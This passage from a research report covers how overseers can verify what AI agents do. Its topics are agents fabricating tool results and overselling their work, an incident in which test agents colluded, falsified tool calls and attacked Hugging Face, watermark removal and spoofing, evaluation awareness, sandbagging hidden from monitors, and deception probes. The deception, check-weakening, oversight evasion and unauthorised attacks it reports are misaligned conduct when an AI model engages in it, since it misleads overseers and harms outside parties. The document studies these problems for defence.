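Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani also tested a filter that runs outside the model. If no tool has returned a usable result, the filter blocks answers that contain tool-call text or values typical of the predictive model. It caught all 612 answers with fake tool-call text and blocked none of 29 legitimate answers that needed no tool. It was much weaker against fabrications that did not look like tool output. Even an expanded version caught only 62% of the unsupported answers the model gave under the neutral prompt.

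In *PEN-STACK*, Mahaboob Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) found a similar pattern in software for designing changes to a genome. They gave models from three families 40 design goals, each requiring six quantities that only a computation could supply. Without tools, the models invented 97–100% of the 240 quantities. When told not to fabricate, two models invented none and the smallest invented five. With tools, none of the models fabricated anything, but the smallest obtained only 27% of the quantities through tool calls, compared with 81% and 84% for the others.

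### Overselling in real use

An agent oversells its work when its report gives the user a better impression than the evidence supports, whether or not it intends to mislead. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code although it had no tool to run it. When users challenged these claims, the model sometimes defended them by inventing more, such as details of a laptop it had supposedly used.

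Overselling also occurs in ordinary software work. Language-model judges compared agents' reports to users with the tool outputs and reasoning in transcripts of 8,600 real coding sessions. They found severe overselling in about 1.8% of sessions. A case counted as severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, such as sending untested code to a live system.

In one session, an agent had to ask a user 16 questions about how a program should behave. The question tool was faulty and returned an acknowledgement each time but no answer. The agent made up an answer to every question and saved them all in a file that other agents would treat as final. The confused user then asked where the answers had come from. This failure resembles those in the benchmark because the tool indicated success without returning a value.

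The judges also found severe cases of agents weakening checks on their own work in about 1.9% of sessions. For example, one agent removed a rule requiring review, merged its code and then restored the rule. Both rates may be too low, because a transcript does not always prove what an agent left out. They may also differ from the rates in other coding work, because the sessions were not a random sample. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour far less often in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra, but those flags do not measure overselling.

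Some of an agent's claims are easy to check against its log. If an agent reports that the tests passed, the log should contain a test run with that result. Claims about the quality of the work are harder to check, because a log may show that the agent opened every file but not whether it examined them properly.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train a model to report its own failures. In December 2025, OpenAI described a version of GPT-5 Thinking that followed its answer with a confession, a separate account of whether it had complied with its instructions. OpenAI rewarded the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer. If it had, the model would have had a reason to conceal its failures.

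In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, including those without misbehaviour. If a model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, a 4.4% rate would mean it failed to confess in 22% of the cases where it misbehaved.

The training made confessions only modestly more honest, and confessing to misbehaviour does not prevent it. A model also cannot confess to a mistake it has not recognised. Because a confession is the model's own account, the training depends on a grader that can tell honest confessions from false ones. Confessions are therefore most useful for finding problems to investigate, and a confession that reports no problems is weaker evidence than a log.

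### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software vulnerabilities. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages through a server that supplied software packages, and began looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to try to learn how the scoring program worked.

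METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the events of 7 to 13 July. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

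#### Falsified tool calls

Many agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, although OpenAI had not set up such a check. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR examined expressed a clear interest in tampering with them. Some gained control of part of the system that ran their tool calls, so a transcript could show one command while a different one ran.

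METR found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All of the falsified calls were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found no sign that agents had used the technique on a large scale, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler falsification.

The agents could not simply edit these transcripts. Some considered altering the logs in their own environments, but correctly concluded that those logs were not the authoritative record. The falsification happened earlier, when the tool system sent false information to the protected record, which stored it accurately.

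The agents' reasoning traces helped expose the tampering because many agents discussed their plans openly and seemed uninterested in falsifying the traces. METR does not know why. An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might have behaved differently.

#### What the investigators could reconstruct

METR had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. To check one record against the other, the investigators chose 100 board messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it.

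This method could not count messages that agents had deleted from the board or sent by another route. The investigators found evidence of other routes but believed these carried only a small share of the communication. They also had to estimate when each action took place, because the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times for each run. OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 tool calls so they could check their estimates.

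Agents may have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By 19 July, they had obtained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR considered it unlikely that they had materially altered the messages, but could not rule it out.

The records were also far too long for three people to read. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, mainly to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. This introduced a new weakness, because the analyses were also summaries written by a model. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

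The analysis agents could also be too charitable. During the attack, one agent submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent summarising this episode did not make clear that the description was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. The investigators saw no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had deliberately misled them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

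#### Warnings and independent records

Some of the evidence was available before the attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report on the incident that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents that were using the package server as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. Staff took the server offline and made changes, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the message board, and testing resumed on 7 July.

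These records were accurate enough to reveal a serious problem, but people interpreted and acted on them poorly. Better protection against forgery would not have been enough.

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack by comparing its records with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had announced a security breach on 16 July without knowing the source. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the breach. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package server.

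The match was strong evidence because the two companies had collected their records separately. To hide the connection by forging records, the agents would have had to change both companies' records in ways that agreed.

### Hash-chained logs

A hash chain makes it possible to detect changes to a log. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns text of any length into a short code called a hash. The same text always produces the same hash, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find a different text that produces it. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

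h_i = H(h_{i−1}, entry_i)

The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h₀. The table shows a three-entry log and what happens if someone changes the first entry and recalculates the chain. The four-character hashes are invented for illustration, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Altered text | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test run: 2 failures | 3fa1 | Test run: 0 failures | b82c |
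| 2 | Agent wrote its report | 90d7 | Agent wrote its report | 417e |
| 3 | Agent submitted its work | c25b | Agent submitted its work | 6d03 |

If someone changes the first entry but leaves the original hashes in place, a check will fail because the new text does not produce 3fa1. If they recalculate every hash, the altered log will look consistent, but anyone who kept the original final hash, c25b, will see that it no longer matches. They can then tell that the log has changed, but not what it originally contained.

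Someone must therefore keep the latest hash where no person or agent who might alter the log can change it, and must update it often. If the harness sends out a hash once an hour, an intruder could rewrite up to an hour of entries before it sends the next hash. A digital signature can show who supplied the hash, but not whether the entries are accurate.

In the July incident, hashes stored outside OpenAI's affected systems could have shown whether agents had altered older messages before OpenAI copied the board. They would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, because the false results would have entered the log as ordinary entries with valid hashes. They also would not have revealed actions that the log never recorded.

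A hash also does not show when someone wrote a document unless independent evidence shows when the hash existed. Mahaboob Ali and colleagues recorded the criteria for ten scientific claims in files protected by hashes, but they acknowledge that this does not independently prove they set the criteria before scoring the results. Eight of the ten claims failed their criteria, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose them afterwards to make the results look good. If they had given the hashes to an outside party before scoring, readers would not have to rely on that inference.

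## Can watermarks and signed origin records be forged?

A hash can show that a file has not changed, but not who or what produced it, which overseers often also need to know. A developer that buys human ratings wants to keep model-written text out of them. A company that receives an order from an AI agent wants to know whose agent sent it. An investigator with a photograph or a log needs to know whether it came from the camera or server named on it.

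Watermarks and signed origin records are meant to show where content came from. A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content, and a signed record is a statement attached to it.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time, and several tokens would often do equally well. A watermark leaves a pattern in these choices. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) described a scheme that researchers still use for comparison. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The division looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The software then adds a constant, δ, to the model's score for every green token, which multiplies the odds of a green token by e^δ.

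With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of about 7.4. If green and red tokens were equally likely, the chance of a green one rises from 50% to 88%. But if one red token had a 99.9% chance, as "Obama" might after "Barack", the chance of a green token rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore barely changes text where only one word fits, and leaves almost no trace in it.

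The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out which tokens were green and counts them. If the text has T tokens, g of them green, and the green list contains a share γ of the vocabulary, the test score is

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Text written without the watermark should contain about γT green tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation around that number. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.5, chance would produce about 100 green tokens, give or take 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens scores

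z = (130 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 4.2

Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at a score of 4, which a 200-token text passes with 129 green tokens. Unmarked text passes about 3 times in 100,000, so a check of a million human texts would wrongly flag about 30. Shorter texts need a larger share of green tokens to pass. A 50-token text with the same 65% share would score only 2.1.

In a test, about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens each had an average of 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of the misses were predictable passages, such as text the model had memorised. A person who repeats a phrase that happens to be green can cause a false alarm, because each repeat adds to the count. The detector can avoid this by counting each phrase once.

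### Commercial watermarks and editing

With Google's SynthID-Text, the model generates candidate tokens with roughly its usual probabilities. The candidates are then compared in pairs over a series of rounds, and random-looking scores derived from the key determine which one wins. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini. Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind test on live Gemini traffic that found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers.

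OpenAI has published figures for its own text watermark. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, and 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words.

Editing does so much damage because each token's place in the pattern depends on the tokens before it. In the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, a token keeps its place only if it and the previous token are both unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, 0.75², or 56%, keep their place. The average score of marked text in their test would fall from 8.4 to about 4.7, still above the threshold. If the pattern depended on four previous tokens instead of one, only 0.75⁵, or 24%, would keep their place, and the score would fall to about 2. Designers may still prefer the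 longer context because it makes the pattern harder for an outsider to learn and imitate.

### Removal and spoofing

Removing the watermark from machine-written content harms people who rely on it to recognise such content, such as a developer who filters model-written answers out of human feedback. Spoofing, which means adding a false mark, harms whoever the mark points to. Someone could put an AI company's watermark on hate speech that its model never wrote, or make an honest worker's writing look machine-made so that they lose their pay. A watermark that is easy to spoof also lets the company disown text that its model did write.

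Making a watermark harder to remove can make it easier to spoof. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes attacks that start from genuine watermarked text and change a few words to reverse its meaning or add something hateful. A watermark that survives light editing will survive these changes too. Some researchers have tied the watermark pattern to the meaning of the text, so that changing the meaning breaks the watermark. This works only if the software detects the change, and general-purpose measures of meaning often miss the effect of changing one word.

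Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, tested attacks on several kinds of watermark. In a case study of schemes like Kirchenbauer's, the detector accepted 98–100% of the texts from one spoofing attack. The success rate fell to 47–64% when the text also had to pass an automatic quality check. The attack needed the model's token probabilities, which a provider can withhold.

When Li and colleagues took text quality into account, they found that general rewriting by another language model was a better way to remove watermarks from ordinary web text than the attack that erased the most marks. Rewriting requires no knowledge of the watermark, while spoofing depends on learning something about its pattern, so removal is usually easier than spoofing.

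However, spoofing is getting easier. In *RLSpoofer* (2026), a small model (4 billion parameters) spoofed one research watermark in 62% of attempts, while the comparison method succeeded in 6% despite having 100 times as many training examples. Neither spoofing result comes from a commercial service, where the rates could differ.

### Testing for a watermark without the key

Most people cannot run the detectors for commercial text watermarks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, access to Claude's detector is limited to eligible organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some companies that must check their own output.

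In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tested whether an outsider could confirm that a model has a watermark. Desyatirikov repeatedly asked Claude Fable 5.1 to copy a phrase containing digits and then choose one of four fruits, varying the digits. A watermark should make some fruits more likely than others, depending on the digits. Anthropic states that the model is watermarked, but none of the first ten versions of the test detected this effect.

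An experiment on an open model showed how a test can miss a working watermark. SynthID-Text does not mark a choice if the same few tokens came before an earlier one. Desyatirikov altered the software to count tokens in the prompt too. The test put the digits in the prompt, so it then measured exactly the choices that the watermark skipped. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude's software works this way.

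A redesigned test had the model assemble a long number itself. On Fable, the probability of the preferred fruit varied by 57 percentage points from number to number, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that had no watermark at the time. The result was still inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some numbers more than others. An open model without a watermark also varied by 59 points in a similar test. Anthropic later added watermarks to the two comparison models, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's without any refusals. This makes the watermark a more likely explanation, but an outsider with only the first results could not have determined whether it caused the variation.

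### Signed records

A digital signature relies on two matching keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a file, software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the hash.

RSA, a widely used signature system, uses a private key to sign a file and a public key to check the signature. In a toy version, the public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. If the file's hash is 4, the signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. A reader calculates 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4 and matches the hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the check fails. Anyone can work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits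 long, which nobody can feasibly factor.

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for signed records attached to images and other files. A record can state which tool made the file, when, and how the file has changed since. The camera or software signs these statements together with a hash of the content, so later changes to either can be detected. A certificate links the public key used to check the signature to a named company or device. An authority signs the certificate, and the program that checks the file has a list of trusted authorities. If an attacker steals a private key or obtains a certificate in someone else's name, the program will accept the forgery until the authority revokes the certificate.

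Signed origin records are hard to forge, but they are easily lost. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, format changes and screenshots can all strip them from an image. OpenAI therefore also gives its images a SynthID watermark, which carries less information but may survive a screenshot.

### A valid signature on a false claim

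On 27 August 2025, Nikon added a C2PA function to its Z6III camera that let photographers load a certificate onto the camera to sign their pictures. Within days, a user named Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function could make it sign an image it had not taken. As heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes, he did not have to break the cryptography. The signature was valid because the camera's own key had produced it.

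Nikon confirmed the problem on 4 September and suspended the service. It told users that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to a notice reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*. Honest photographers lost their proof too, because the signatures did not distinguish their pictures from false ones.

Revocation also works only if someone checks for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the available checking tools did not check for revocation by default. Horshack's images correctly failed only when he switched that check on.

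Signed agent logs have the same weakness, because a signature would still be valid if the log contained false tool results like those in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

Signatures could still help attribute an agent's actions. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) summarises European Commission guidelines under which agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for, including at steps like authorisation and reporting. Any program can write such a statement, and a text watermark cannot confirm it. Claude's watermark, for example, carries no information about the user or the conversation. A signature made with the user's key would be much harder to fake, but it would show only that something with access to the key made the request. An agent that holds the key can sign an order its user never approved.

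### Watermarks that anyone can check

In the scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the same key marks text and detects the mark. If a provider published the key to let anyone check texts, anyone could also forge the mark. *Publicly Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme that avoids this by hiding a digital signature in the choice of words. The provider marks text with a private key, and anyone can check it with the public one.

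Embedding a signature in text requires longer text and more computing, and makes the watermark less tolerant of editing. Suppose a signature has 300 bits and each block of ten tokens carries one bit. The model writes a block, and the software has it rewrite the block until the block's hash gives the right bit. Each block takes two attempts on average, which doubles the computing needed to write the text. The full signature needs 3,000 tokens, or more than 2,000 words. Putting two bits in each block would halve the length but raise the average to four attempts per block.

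Predictable text is a problem here too, because a model that can write a block only one way cannot change the block's hash. Editing harms a signature more than a statistical watermark, because a single wrong bit makes the signature fail, while the watermark needs only a surplus of green tokens. Error-correcting codes can repair some of the damage, but they add bits, which require even more text.

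Most watermarks depend on software that runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without that software. Christ, Gunn and colleagues instead change the model's parameters so that its output carries the mark. They prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove this watermark.

### Marking duties in the European Union

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that entered the EU market on or after that day, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities handle most enforcement.

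Under a separate duty, also in force since 2 August, businesses and public bodies that use AI systems must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has controlled it, but correcting the spelling does not count as review.

Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that the code generally calls for several layers of marking. Anthropic, for instance, combines text watermarks with C2PA records on files.

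The exemptions cover much of what overseers of AI agents would want to trace. Providers do not have to mark source code, short sequences of letters or numbers, or messages between machines that are never exposed to people. The code a coding agent writes and the instructions it sends to other agents can therefore lawfully go unmarked.

Coverage also varies by place. Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because it has no durable way to limit the marks to one region. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU within weeks and let API customers opt in. A crowdworker in the United States could therefore paste a ChatGPT answer that never had a watermark.

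### What a missing mark shows

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 critiques of about 200 tokens each from workers, who took 300 of them from a chatbot whose watermark performs like OpenAI's. The detector misses 60 of the 300 and clears 693 of the 700 human critiques. Chatbot text then makes up 8% of the critiques that pass, down from 30% before the check. If the workers change a quarter of the words in the chatbot critiques, the detector misses 249 and the share rises to 26%. If they use a model without a watermark, the share stays at about 30%.

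Many critiques are also too short to watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, explained that the threshold for very short texts is 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words (as reported in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). A one-sentence comment is far shorter, and a rating on a five-point scale has no words to mark.

Providers are therefore cautious about negative results. OpenAI's image checker gives no definite result when it finds neither a watermark nor a signed record. Anthropic says its detector cannot confirm that a person wrote a text or determine whether another company's model did.

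A detected watermark is better evidence, and it has one advantage over keystroke records because it survives retyping as long as the words stay the same. But it shows only that the model probably chose many of the words. If someone writes an argument in Portuguese and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries a watermark even though the reasoning is theirs. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press releases drafted by people could acquire a watermark when staff use Claude to translate or tidy them. Anthropic expects light proofreading to leave too few of the model's words to detect, but its detector cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

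The reverse case, in which an AI's judgement is passed off as a person's, is harder for anyone buying human judgement. A worker can ask a chatbot which of two answers is better, then explain the choice in their own words. The explanation carries no watermark. A signature from the worker's verified account would correctly show who submitted it, and a signed recording of every keystroke would correctly show that a person typed it, but neither would show that the preference was the chatbot's.

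## Are test scores and internal activations harder to fake?

When developers doubt what a model writes about itself, they can test what it does, for instance by asking it dangerous questions or giving it an opportunity to cheat. They can also read its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token.

A high score on a difficult test is hard to fake, because a model without the ability would have to cheat or have seen the answers, but any model can fake a low score by answering wrongly. Tests of conduct have a similar weakness, because a model that can tell when it is being tested can behave well during the test and differently afterwards.

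### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 12 models with 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions about each transcript, and the transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. These scores were used to calculate each model's AUROC, another name for the AUC used to assess peer prediction. The AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

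Differences in which model had written the assistant's replies accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on real conversations, and questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked poorly on another. Li and colleagues adjusted for both problems. Because they asked the models directly, their results show that models can recognise tests, but not how often they do so unprompted.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes recognising a test from mentioning it and from acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a large gap between recognising a test and mentioning it. In six open models, test prompts could be partly separated from real ones using the models' activations, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's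 responses to an honesty test showed no sign of awareness, and the activations barely predicted which responses would show it. Counting a model's remarks about being tested is therefore a poor way to measure how often it recognises a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. Adjusting the model's activations made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

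Some evaluators already discount good results when a model seems aware that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo therefore concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

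In OpenAI's own simulation of coding work, Astra's traces showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Awareness that appears in the traces therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, although unspoken awareness might.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also look more dangerous than it is. When the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, the model attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access. In its reasoning traces, Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it thought the targets were not real, the test overstates the danger. The Institute is investigating whether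 this was the case.

### Reasoning about graders

A model can also reason about what earns a reward without deciding whether it is being tested. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this metagaming, which they define as a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it was given.

They tested the alignment and abilities of versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive points in reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities, before any safety training. They used another model to look for metagaming in the traces. Over this period, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 recognised a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on the ability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test. Longer traces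 don't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a test where trace length stayed about the same.

In one test, o3 was given an impossible programming task. It speculated about whether hidden tests might run after it submitted its work and catch its workaround. In another, it answered a survey privately and then had to give a safety review board a copy of its answers. It considered lying, but wondered whether a hidden evaluation would compare the two sets of answers.

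The researchers found that o3's reasoning about evaluation increased over training when they told it that a high score would block its deployment, but they found no such increase when they told it that a low score would. On many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed similarly high during this phase, even though o3 reasoned more about oversight.

OpenAI then gave o3 safety training before releasing it. The table compares the model at the end of the earlier phase with the released version.

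| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| High scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether the apparent success in the log meant that the model had learned to act honestly for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its reasoning about graders, because their method detects only what appears in the trace. They also chose scenarios likely to provoke this reasoning, and it was far rarer in real use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. They studied only o3 in depth, though they report similar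 increases in more recent training runs.

### Sandbagging

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. It matters most for tests of dangerous abilities, because developers use the scores to decide which safeguards a model needs. The released o3 sandbagged in 10.8% of samples when a high score would block its deployment, although nobody had instructed it to underperform. This is evidence that o3 has some inclination to sandbag, but the situation was artificial and the researchers had supplied the motive.

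OpenAI instead tested how well GPT-6 Astra could underperform when told to. The model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, fell from 84.8% to 68.9%, or about 64 fewer correct answers on the 400 questions used. If a developer required stronger safeguards for any model scoring above 75%, the lower score would wrongly exempt this one.

OpenAI reports the same fall for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra hid its sandbagging much better. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, a monitor looking for sandbagging in the traces caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. When OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its trace, Astra did not hide its sandbagging. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company would "likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions to sandbag, so the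 experiment does not show that it would sandbag without being told to.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) tested how well people could detect sandbagging in unfamiliar models. One team prepared five models. It trained two to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave the other three odd habits that did not affect their scores, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify which models were underperforming by reading transcripts, varying prompts and probing activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one that was sandbagging and wrongly flagging the three that were not.

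The sandbagging models were hard to spot partly because they had learned to imitate a weaker model, so their mistakes looked ordinary. The second team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly.

Training was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so an increase did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This matters less to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do. However, training on other tests did not work. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goal.

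### How a linear probe works

A wrong answer looks the same whether the model made a mistake or gave it deliberately, but the model's activations may differ between the two cases. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to detect such a difference.

To build a probe for lying, researchers collect examples in which a model makes true statements and others in which it says things it knows are false. They run each example through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at a single token. Each example then consists of a long list of numbers, h, and a label, y, which is 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest statement. The probe turns the list into a probability:

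p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, and w · h means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The constant b shifts the total, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's formula. Training adjusts w and b to make this error small across all the examples:

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training produced the weights 1.5 and −0.5 with b = −1. For a statement with activations 2 and 1, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so p is about 0.82. For a statement with activations 0.5 and 1, the total is −0.75, so p is about 0.32.

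The researchers must then decide how high p has to be to raise an alarm. They can run the probe on 10,000 ordinary answers that they assume are honest and set the threshold at the value of p that only 100 of the answers exceed. This gives a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only for text that resembles those answers.

Some probes are simpler. Heidari and colleagues used the difference between the average activations for two groups of prompts as the weights, and needed only 16 pairs of prompts. Other probes combine activations from several layers and many tokens.

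### How often deception probes are right

In the most quoted early result, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found an error in the released code. The probe scored whole answers, but the code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

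*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on tool-using agents under pressure. Its falsification probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-alarm rate of 2% and only 18.9% at 1%. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, including those with too many false alarms to be practical. The agents were Gemini models, but the researchers read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed records of the runs. The probe therefore detected deception recognisable from those records, without access to the deceiving model's internal state.

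*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest recent results. The researchers trained probes on 152,980 transcripts and tested them on agents instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their assigned work. For the agent built on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotaging steps than a language model reading the agent's actions, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and was much cheaper to run. The researchers set each threshold on the same runs they used to measure detection, so the false-alarm rate could differ in practice.

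They also trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With users of the free service, it behaved like the original model.

| Test | False-alarm rate | Deception caught |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, as first reported | 1% | At least 96% |
| The same probe, corrected by Cooney and colleagues | 1% | 73.2% |
| *AgentDecept*, falsification by agents | 2% | 56.8% |
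| *AgentDecept*, falsification by agents | 1% | 18.9% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials to business customers | 2% | 94% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, denials to free users | 2% | 2% |

The last two rows describe the same model denying the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts with free users may not "believe" that it has the goal. If an auditor questioned the model as a free user, the probe would therefore not flag the denial, even though it works very well in the other setting.

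Even at the better result, the probe would raise many false alarms where lies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 answers were lies, it would catch about nine and wrongly flag about 200 honest answers.

### Transfer to new settings

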